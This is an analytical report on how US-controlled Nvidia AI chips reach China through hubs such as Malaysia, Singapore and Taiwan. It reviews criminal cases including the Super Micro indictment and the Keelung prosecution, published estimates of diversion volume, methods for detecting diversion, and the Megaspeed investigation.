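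The percentages can make the quantities seem larger than they are. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan grew about tenfold between 2021 and 2023, from roughly €0.3 billion to €2.7 billion, while direct EU exports to Russia fell from about €89 billion to €38 billion. Even if all the additional goods sent to Kyrgyzstan had ended up in Russia, they would have replaced only about 5% of the lost trade. Trade value is a poor guide to military supplies, though, because many missiles can be built with a few million euros' worth of chips.

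Economists at the Bank of Finland reported in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised their prices for controlled goods sold to Russia by about 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 9% for other customers. For ball bearings, the value of sales to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price roughly doubled. Measuring this trade only in dollars would therefore overstate Russia's supply. Some of the price increase may reflect better bearings or false invoices, but a difference this large probably means that the controls made supplies more expensive without cutting them off.

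In March 2023, after American and European pressure, Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods to Russia. Turkish companies could still import such goods and resell them to Russia, and that trade continued. The larger change came after December 2023, when President Biden threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Turkish banks began to delay or refuse payments from Russia, and Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in early 2024.

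The banks had much more to lose than the traders, because a large bank could not operate without dollars, while a small trading company in Istanbul could close and reopen under another name. Banks also had little reason to examine each sale when they could refuse Russian business altogether, so Turkish exporters of legal goods had trouble getting paid too.

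## How do controlled AI chips pass through hubs to China?

Criminal cases give the most detailed accounts of how AI chips reach China without a licence. American prosecutors have brought several since 2025, and prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, brought another in August 2026. An indictment or a criminal complaint is only an accusation, and a guilty plea is one defendant's admission, which does not bind anyone else charged in the case. The cases are also a skewed sample, because they include only schemes that investigators noticed, and all the American ones discussed here involved a company in the United States. A Malaysian reseller who bought from another Malaysian firm would be much less likely to end up in an American court.

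### The stages of the route

The alleged schemes followed a similar sequence, although some skipped a stage.

1. Someone with customers in China finds or sets up a company that can buy AI chips without alarming the seller.
2. The company orders servers from a manufacturer, or chips from a reseller, and gives a false account of who will use them. The money often comes from China.
3. An exporter ships the goods to a country for which they need no licence.
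4. Workers there store the goods and sometimes repack them.
5. A freight company takes them to mainland China or Hong Kong.

The hub matters most at the third stage. Until November 2026, exporters could generally send AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent company. The shipping papers could give the true port and consignee and be false only about the end user, so an officer who compared every line with the cargo might have found nothing wrong. American sugar merchants relied on the same literal accuracy around 1800.

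Each stop also separates people who together could have worked out what was being shipped and where it was going. The manufacturer knows exactly what is in the box but has only the buyer's word for where it will be used, while the freight company at the hub knows the next address but may not know what it is carrying.

### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

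The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that servers were diverted to China through a Southeast Asian buyer, identified only as Company-1. In the alleged scheme, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if for their own firm. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H200 chip, its predecessor the H100 and the newer B200, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

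The servers left Taiwan, moved away from China and then doubled back towards it. This detour would not have stood out in trade data, because lawful re-exports often take similar routes.

The Justice Department says Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025. News reports such as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) treat this as the value of the technology that the defendants conspired to divert. But the department explicitly alleges only that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China, between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors may well believe that nearly all of the $2.5 billion worth went there, but they don't say so outright.

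As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted. It also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

In August 2025, a compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas in a rented warehouse and that the real servers had already left for China. They say there were thousands of replicas in total. EconoTimes also reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

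Even a genuine count of 2,107 servers would probably have left much of what Company-1 bought unexplained. Taiwan News puts the market value of each server in the later Keelung case at NT$10 million, about $316,000. At that price, 2,107 servers would be worth about $670 million, roughly a quarter of Company-1's purchases over the two years. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and the rest could have been in other warehouses or not yet delivered. But an auditor with the sales ledger had good reason to ask where the other servers were.

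The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection of Company-1's purchases in December 2025, which the indictment calls a post-shipment verification (an end-use check after delivery). Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for the inspection by moving labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras filmed them, and EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. It also reports an allegation that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer.

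Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The first three were charged in March, and the obstruction count is new. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that a court filing disclosed the plea on 9 October. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which may refer to a later document, since the plea was already public by then. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court has set his sentencing for September 2027.

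One participant has now admitted that there was a conspiracy, but the role of Super Micro's managers is still only alleged. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and was still denying the charges after Sun's plea (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). He is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. If Sun testifies against Liaw, the defence will point out that Sun has an interest in reducing his own sentence.

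Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, as the company stresses in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the three men deceived the company. That fits the indictment, in which the compliance team is the main target of the alleged deception. But one of the three sat on the board, and the company's independent directors have since opened an investigation that also covers its entire export compliance programme.

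### Los Angeles and Tampa

Two other American cases involve much smaller firms. In one, prosecutors in Los Angeles filed a complaint in August 2025 against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28. Prosecutors said their business, ALX Solutions, started shortly after the first chip controls. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped* (2025), they allegedly sent chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China.

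Investigators compared ALX's export records with its payments. The firm had made at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, none of which had paid it. Its payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Both the shipments and the source of the payments resemble red flags on BIS's list, but a customs officer in Singapore would see only the shipments, because the payments went to a bank account in the United States.

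EconoTimes notes that the paperwork for these shipments looked valid when they left because neither destination required a licence. At least one shipment, in December 2024, allegedly also carried a false description of the chips. Officers later searched ALX's office and seized the defendants' phones, where they say they found messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade American law.

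In November 2025 prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged four people with a similar scheme. Two of them owned the buyer, Janford Realtor, which had never taken part in a property deal. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that Janford sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China.

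According to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, US attorney Greg Kehoe asked why Janford, a Tampa realty company, was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. An honest supplier might have asked the same question, but prosecutors say Janford's supplier, Brian Raymond, was part of the conspiracy. They accuse Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, of selling Janford the chips for illegal export. BIS's red flags can do little when the seller already knows the export is illegal, except make a later prosecution easier.

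Both accounts describe the charges as they stood in 2025. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants across five American cases by December 2026. It reports guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence, but does not match most of these outcomes to particular cases.

### Houston

The Houston case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, involves the largest sum that any defendant outside the Super Micro case has acknowledged. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, so the total may include chips that never left the United States. The department also says that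 more than $50 million from China funded the scheme and that shipping papers misstated the goods and the recipients.

In December 2025 prosecutors announced charges against two more men, Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), each is accused of conspiring independently with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. Gong allegedly hired workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers do this in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

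Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* treats the schemes Gong and Yuan are charged with as separate from Hsu's, while some other reports combine them. The difference matters because Hsu's guilty plea does not prove the relabelling. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* describes how some of the buyers got the chips, allegedly by saying the hardware was for customers in the United States or in third countries to which it could be exported without a licence. Export papers then described the hardware as generic computer parts, and workers shipped it or prepared it for shipment to China and Hong Kong. A diverter could therefore benefit from naming a third country as the destination even if the chips never went there.

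The Justice Department announced the case on the day in December 2025 that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s. The new policy did not help the defendants, who had no licence, but it must have made it harder to explain to the public why the offence was serious.

### The Keelung indictment

The Taiwanese case also began with an order for Super Micro servers. In 2025 Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese sales company, arranged to buy 130 of them with Nvidia B300 chips. According to false documents, the servers would stay in Taiwan, in space rented from Chief Telecom, a data-centre operator. Keelung prosecutors allege that 74 of them reached China.

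Nvidia and Super Micro had rules against diversion. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, identify the end user and promise not to resell. Staff also had to inspect the site for orders of more than eight servers, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*.

Prosecutors in Keelung say the defendants knew that Chief Telecom lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language report by Taiwan's Central News Agency, gives the fullest account of how the order got through. A manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly emailed his superiors that the check was complete and asked them to approve the sale. He is also accused of hiding that Flying Tiger was short of money and that a Chinese company was paying. The alleged conspirators in the Super Micro case had to build replicas to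 get past an audit, but if the Keelung prosecutors are right, the manager's email was enough to get this order through.

The servers were to arrive in three transactions, of 2, 64 and 64 units. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) says the first Chinese buyer could not pay, so the head of a Taiwanese distributor allegedly introduced another. In the second transaction, a sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan branch allegedly let a colleague know he was aware of the illegal sale and agreed to share the proceeds with that colleague. If true, this would help explain why nobody inside the branch reported the deal.

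The 74 servers took three routes. Fifty went through Indonesia, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 16 went straight from Taiwan to China, according to 何 (2026) in *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰*. Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped another 56 servers bound for a company in Japan. Flying Tiger had allegedly taken control of a Japanese company in February 2025 to use as an intermediate stop, though that may have been a different company.

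Reports disagree on what the organiser earned from the 74 servers. Focus Taiwan says he received more than $21.2 million in "illicit proceeds", while 王 calls the same sum profit. If the sum was his total revenue, he sold hard-to-get machines for about $287,000 each, less than their market value of about $316,000. If it was profit, his Chinese customers may have paid nearly double the market value. Profit makes more sense for an illegal sale, but the market value came from an early report and may be too low.

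They also disagree on who the defendants are. Some articles say that Taiwan charged nine people over the exports, and others say eight. Both Taipei Times (2026) and Focus Taiwan follow the prosecutors' statement of 24 August, and together they settle the matter. Prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery over the exports:

- a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office
- two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch
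- the chief executive of Albatron, a Super Micro distributor
- a project manager at Chief Telecom
- the head of a customs clearance firm
- the head of an international trading company
- the president of Flying Tiger.

Prosecutors charged the ninth defendant, the head of Quintai Electronics, in a related case about money taken from Albatron. They say he issued false invoices to hide the transfer of about NT$39 million ($1.2 million). The man who actually ran Flying Tiger is still wanted, and prosecutors have not indicted him.

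The head of Quintai and the chief executive of Albatron have admitted taking the money, according to 王, and prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with them on that charge. The exports are still only alleged. Prosecutors described the Nvidia manager as evasive and want the maximum five-year sentence for him and three others.

None of the eight is charged with the export itself. 何 writes that sending the servers from Taiwan to China did not directly break Taiwanese law, although it was subject to American law. Taiwan News had earlier reported that such exports were prohibited. The charges fit 何's account better, since they concern lies to employers, suppliers and officials. Singapore's prosecutors similarly brought fraud charges.

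### Where was a hub necessary?

The Keelung case is the best evidence that chips can reach China without a hub. The same people allegedly sent 16 servers directly and 58 through other countries, so they chose the detour. They may have wanted to spread the risk of a seizure, or the buyers may have had agents in Indonesia. They did need a Taiwanese company with a believable data centre, because neither Nvidia nor Super Micro would have approved the sale to a Chinese company.

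Company-1 provided the same service in the Super Micro case, on a far larger scale. A manufacturer knows what it is selling, so nobody could have passed off $2.5 billion worth of servers as something else. The false statement had to be about the customer, and the customer had to be in a country where American law allowed the sale. A company in Southeast Asia met this condition, and its warehouse also gave the auditors a site to inspect. A buyer in another country without a licence requirement might have worked just as well if it could explain such a large order.

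In the Houston case, by contrast, people willing to smuggle the chips already had them, and could misdescribe the cargo and send it towards China or Hong Kong. The Los Angeles and Tampa cases fall somewhere in between. By shipping through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the exporters could name a lawful destination, which was safer than misdescribing the cargo. But ALX allegedly misdescribed at least one cargo too, and could perhaps have shipped it directly.

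These five cases suggest that diverters need a foreign intermediary mainly to deceive the manufacturer. Customs is easier to get past, and a false label may be enough. Five cases cannot establish a general rule, especially since a direct shipment with good false papers might never be discovered. They do suggest that the licence requirement BIS extended to five countries in November 2026 would have affected some of these schemes more than others. It would have covered the first leg of the Los Angeles and Tampa shipments, and probably Company-1's orders. It would not have stopped diverters from labelling an H200 as a computer part, and it does not cover Japan, where the last Keelung servers were going.

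Border officers found the goods in only one of the cases, at Keelung. In the others, the published evidence came mostly from payment records, phones, cameras and an undercover agent. The Royal Navy's searches at Kirkwall had similarly depended on outside information.

The table lists Hsu separately from Gong and Yuan because he has admitted his offences and they deny theirs.

| Case and status | Hub | Goods | Value | Alleged or admitted concealment | How it came to light |
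|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, Chang is at large | Taiwan, then an unnamed Southeast Asian country | Servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips | $2.5 billion in sales to Company-1, with at least $510 million allegedly diverted | False end-user papers, unmarked boxes, replica servers | Company holds and audits came first; cameras later filmed preparations for a Commerce inspection |
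| Los Angeles: alleged in August 2025 | Singapore and Malaysia | Advanced GPUs | Tens of millions of dollars | Freight forwarders as consignees, at least one false description | Export and business records, then seized phones |
| Tampa: alleged in November 2025 | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s; officers stopped ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s | More than $3.89 million received from China | A property company as buyer, false destinations | Officers disrupted the last two exports |
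| Houston, Hsu: pleaded guilty | None needed; goods went to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | False descriptions and recipients | Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation |
| Houston, Gong and Yuan: both deny the charges | Links to a Hong Kong logistics company | Nvidia GPUs | More than $30 million seized | False brand labels, in Gong's case | An undercover agent in a New Jersey warehouse |
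| Keelung: exports alleged, theft from Albatron partly admitted | Indonesia for 50 servers, Japan and Hong Kong for 8, none for 16 | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | About $41 million for all 130 at the reported market value | False end-user papers, a false report of a site check | Customs officers stopped the last 56 servers |

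## How many chips are diverted, and how can anyone tell?

Court cases cover only the schemes investigators noticed, so adding them up would undercount the total. Researchers have instead built models that start from known cases and estimate the rest. Recent central estimates run to hundreds of thousands of chips, but the ranges are so wide that diversion could be either a minor source of China's AI computing power or its main one.

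### The published estimates

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly the low thousands, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

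The 2025 estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a plausible value for each unknown at random, works out the total, and repeats this many times to show how far the answer could vary. The simulation covers two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip designers, and send on part of what they buy. The number of front companies and the size of their orders come from news reports where possible, so the result assumes that the operations journalists found resemble those they missed.

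If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the AI training compute China acquired in 2024. The estimated range is 1% to 40%.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is close to the model's median, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same servers, and some may have none to sell. The listings also leave out chips that buyers had already collected.

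In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure to account for errors, then divided it by the share of diversion that investigators and journalists detect, which it estimated at about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%.

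The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of diversion that investigators and journalists detect. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If the detection rate is 25%, the total is 600,000. At 10% it is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is less than 190,000. These last two totals are close to the ends of Epoch's own range for the export side, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch based its estimate of that rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

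On the Chinese side, Epoch followed CNAS in multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In a mid-range example, 75 sellers who each sold 1,600 chips a year would sell 120,000. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, so the year's total would be about 146,000. A few very large sellers could raise this a lot, and the top of the range on this side is 2.3 million H100-equivalents for the whole period.

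Epoch then averaged the two estimates, which narrowed the range. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either estimate. Averaging can justify a narrower range if the errors in the two estimates are independent. But both include some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

Epoch also describes an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who projected CNAS's 2024 figure through 2025.

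| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Unreported schemes resemble reported ones |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS's figure is sound and can be projected forward |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 466,000 chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | About a quarter of diversion comes to light |

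The estimates agree fairly well once they use the same unit and period. Epoch's median estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips. But ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method, so their agreement adds little confidence. None of the estimates covers 2026. Epoch also leaves out chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely.

### Court cases

Court cases provide good evidence about particular schemes, but a few large schemes make up most of any total. About nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list come from Company-1 (the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case) and Megaspeed (a Singapore cloud company under investigation).

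Epoch's list counts all $2.5 billion worth of servers that Company-1 bought, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although its model allows for as little as half. Epoch notes that the indictment accuses the defendants of diverting "most of the servers" ordered at their direction. The only amount prosecutors specify, $510 million, would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents if the mix of chips were the same.

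A total based on court cases can be too high if prosecutors overstate what happened or include chips that never arrived. It is more likely to be too low, because it leaves out smugglers who weren't caught. Cases also take time to become public, so the most recent months appear to have had less smuggling than they did.

### Shipment records

Shipment records list individual consignments, often with a description, a value and the names of the sender and receiver. They can reveal trade that no prosecutor has noticed, but they depend on what the sender wrote.

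C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, searched such records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, slightly less than one of the servers in the Keelung case.

C4ADS also looked at Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. Universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts and through companies without credentials. These records help show who uses the chips. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

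Both figures are best read as lower bounds. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the available documents, so it would have missed an H200 described as a "computer part". The purchasing records cover only about six months. Prosecutors allege that servers worth 38 times as much as all 50 shipments went to China through Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025.

The 50 shipments are also a poor sample of the whole trade. Smugglers who name the chip in the paperwork are probably careless or work where nobody checks, and they may use different routes from more careful smugglers. The study shows that chips went through these three countries, but we can't tell from it which hub handles the most.

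### Mirror statistics

Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports to a partner with the partner's recorded imports from that country. Suppose Malaysia reports exporting $300 million of servers to Thailand, but Thailand reports importing only $180 million from Malaysia. The other $120 million of servers may have gone to China under papers that named a Thai buyer.

The mismatch could have several innocent explanations. Servers that left Malaysia in December may have arrived in January. Thai officials may have recorded servers made in Taiwan as imports from Taiwan, because import statistics often use the country of origin. Some goods may only have been in transit through Thailand. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, so even accurate figures rarely match.

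The method can also miss diversion. Customs codes group AI servers with other computers, so a few hundred diverted machines can go unnoticed in a large trade in ordinary ones. If a trader gives the same false description at both ends, the two records match. Errors in the data are also much more likely to mislead someone following a single product between two countries than they were to mislead Fisman and colleagues, who could look for a pattern across thousands of products in Hong Kong's trade.

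### Imports and installed capacity

An investigator can compare a hub's imports of AI chips with the electricity available to run them, much as Sir Samuel Evans compared lard shipments with Denmark's normal imports in the Kim case.

Suppose a hub imports 100,000 accelerators and its data centres have 60 megawatts available for them. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the data centres can power about 43,000 of them (60,000 kilowatts divided by 1.4). The other 57,000 could be in several places.

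| Where the other 57,000 might be | Innocent or guilty? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| In boxes, waiting for a new data centre to get power | Innocent | Serial numbers from opened boxes, building contracts and a date for the grid connection |
| In a data centre that the capacity figure missed | Innocent | Leases, electricity bills and a site visit |
| In Japan or another country where the owner may send them | Innocent if the buyer is eligible | Export papers and serial numbers confirmed by the receiver |
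| Nowhere, because the import figure counts repaired servers twice | Innocent | Serial numbers matched across shipments |
| With another company in the hub | Depends on the buyer and what it does next | The buyer's ownership, premises and stock |
| In China, after a local trader resold them under false papers | Guilty | Payments, freight records and chips found in China |
| In China, because a front company bought them for a customer there | Guilty | The source of the money, messages between the parties and false leases |

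Several of these explanations can be true at once. If 30,000 chips are in boxes in a warehouse and 15,000 are in Japan, 12,000 are still unaccounted for. An owner who shows an inspector the warehouse has explained only about half the gap.

The estimate also depends heavily on how much power each chip needs. The hub could run 60,000 chips at 1 kilowatt each but only 30,000 at 2 kilowatts, so the gap could be anywhere from 40,000 to 70,000 chips. Timing matters just as much. If 57,000 of the chips arrived in the past six months and new data centres usually wait that long for electricity, the wait may account for the whole gap. A second comparison a year later would be more informative, because chips this expensive should have moved from the warehouse to a working data centre by then.

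A hub could have a diversion problem even if its data centres had enough power to run every chip it imported. Sixty megawatts of capacity shows how many chips a site could run, but it is little evidence that they are there. Buyers can also fake capacity, as in the alleged false leases for Company-1. Meter readings are better evidence, but they can include electricity used by other computers. Only serial numbers can show that the chips in the racks are the ones that came through customs.

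### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is the best-known real example of such a gap. The company rents out AI computing power from Singapore and was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the Chinese state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. By late 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Epoch AI quotes investigative reporting that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

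This is stronger evidence than a comparison with electricity supply, because Nvidia was counting hardware, but it doesn't show where the other 50,000 went. Some could have been in storage or arrived after the count. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Megaspeed's ownership matters because a Chinese parent would have made its purchases subject to a licence. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that in November 2023 a holding company owned by Alice Huang, later Megaspeed's chief executive, transferred Megaspeed to a newly registered Singapore firm. Three weeks earlier, the United States had tightened its controls on sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

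The company had no customers or experience in cloud computing at the time, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. All this should have prompted hard questions under BIS's red-flag guidance, but a new company with one large Chinese customer could also have been a lawful business. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese firms to rent chips abroad.

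Reporters have since found restricted chips in China at places linked to Alice Huang. In November 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), in The Business Times, reported that one data centre had a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Days later, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, traced nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui.

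If each server held eight chips, as is common, the total would be about 3,200 chips, or 6% of the gap. The link to Alice Huang also doesn't prove that the servers came through Megaspeed. But the licensing policy for China doesn't cover chips as powerful as the GB300, so somebody very probably diverted that cabinet.

The official inquiries into Megaspeed have been slow to produce public findings. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and local officers did an on-site check in Singapore, and the Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. House Democrats have asked whether anyone halted the Commerce inquiry. Singapore has also been investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

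In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can act on such a risk without deciding whether any diversion occurred, so the listing is weak evidence about the missing 50,000.

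Nvidia has given several accounts of what it knew. In late 2025 it said it had found no evidence of diversion. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Slashdot's *The Most Glaring Contradiction in Jensen Huang's Testimony* (2026). On December 1 Huang told House investigators that he couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped.

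Two days later, Huang told senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect some servers that were still in boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Unless Nvidia opened those boxes later, it can't have counted every chip.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. McGuire says Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres could buy without a licence because the controls don't prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. A record of Nvidia's direct sales would therefore understate what Megaspeed received.

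### Nvidia's changing position

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Members of Congress later cited the remark in their *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing*, along with Nvidia's argument that its large systems are hard to hide or move.

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked Jensen Huang whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang answered, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He blamed "sources of leakages" along a complicated supply chain.

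Huang's denial was already hard to defend in May 2025, because Singapore had brought its fraud case over servers and journalists had interviewed several Chinese sellers. He testified that he learned of the US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). An investigation doesn't prove diversion, and he may have meant that Nvidia itself had confirmed no cases, but his claim was much broader. According to Tom's Hardware, a bipartisan group of senators wrote that his denials "were not simply wrong in hindsight".

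The admission deserves more weight than the denial because it was against Nvidia's interest. But it is narrow, since Huang gave no number and did not concede that Megaspeed had diverted anything. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Scott asked about the past tense, but Huang's answer was about smuggling in general.

McGuire considers the number of diverted chips the most important thing the hearings could have established, but they did not. He argues that investigators now need to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

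## What can hub governments check, and why do some hold back?

Many of the data centres McGuire wants investigators to count are in countries where re-exporting AI chips to China may be legal under local law. Customs officers can hold a shipment only under their own country's law. Most hubs have matched their controls to lists that many governments drew up together, but the United States wrote its AI chip controls by itself.

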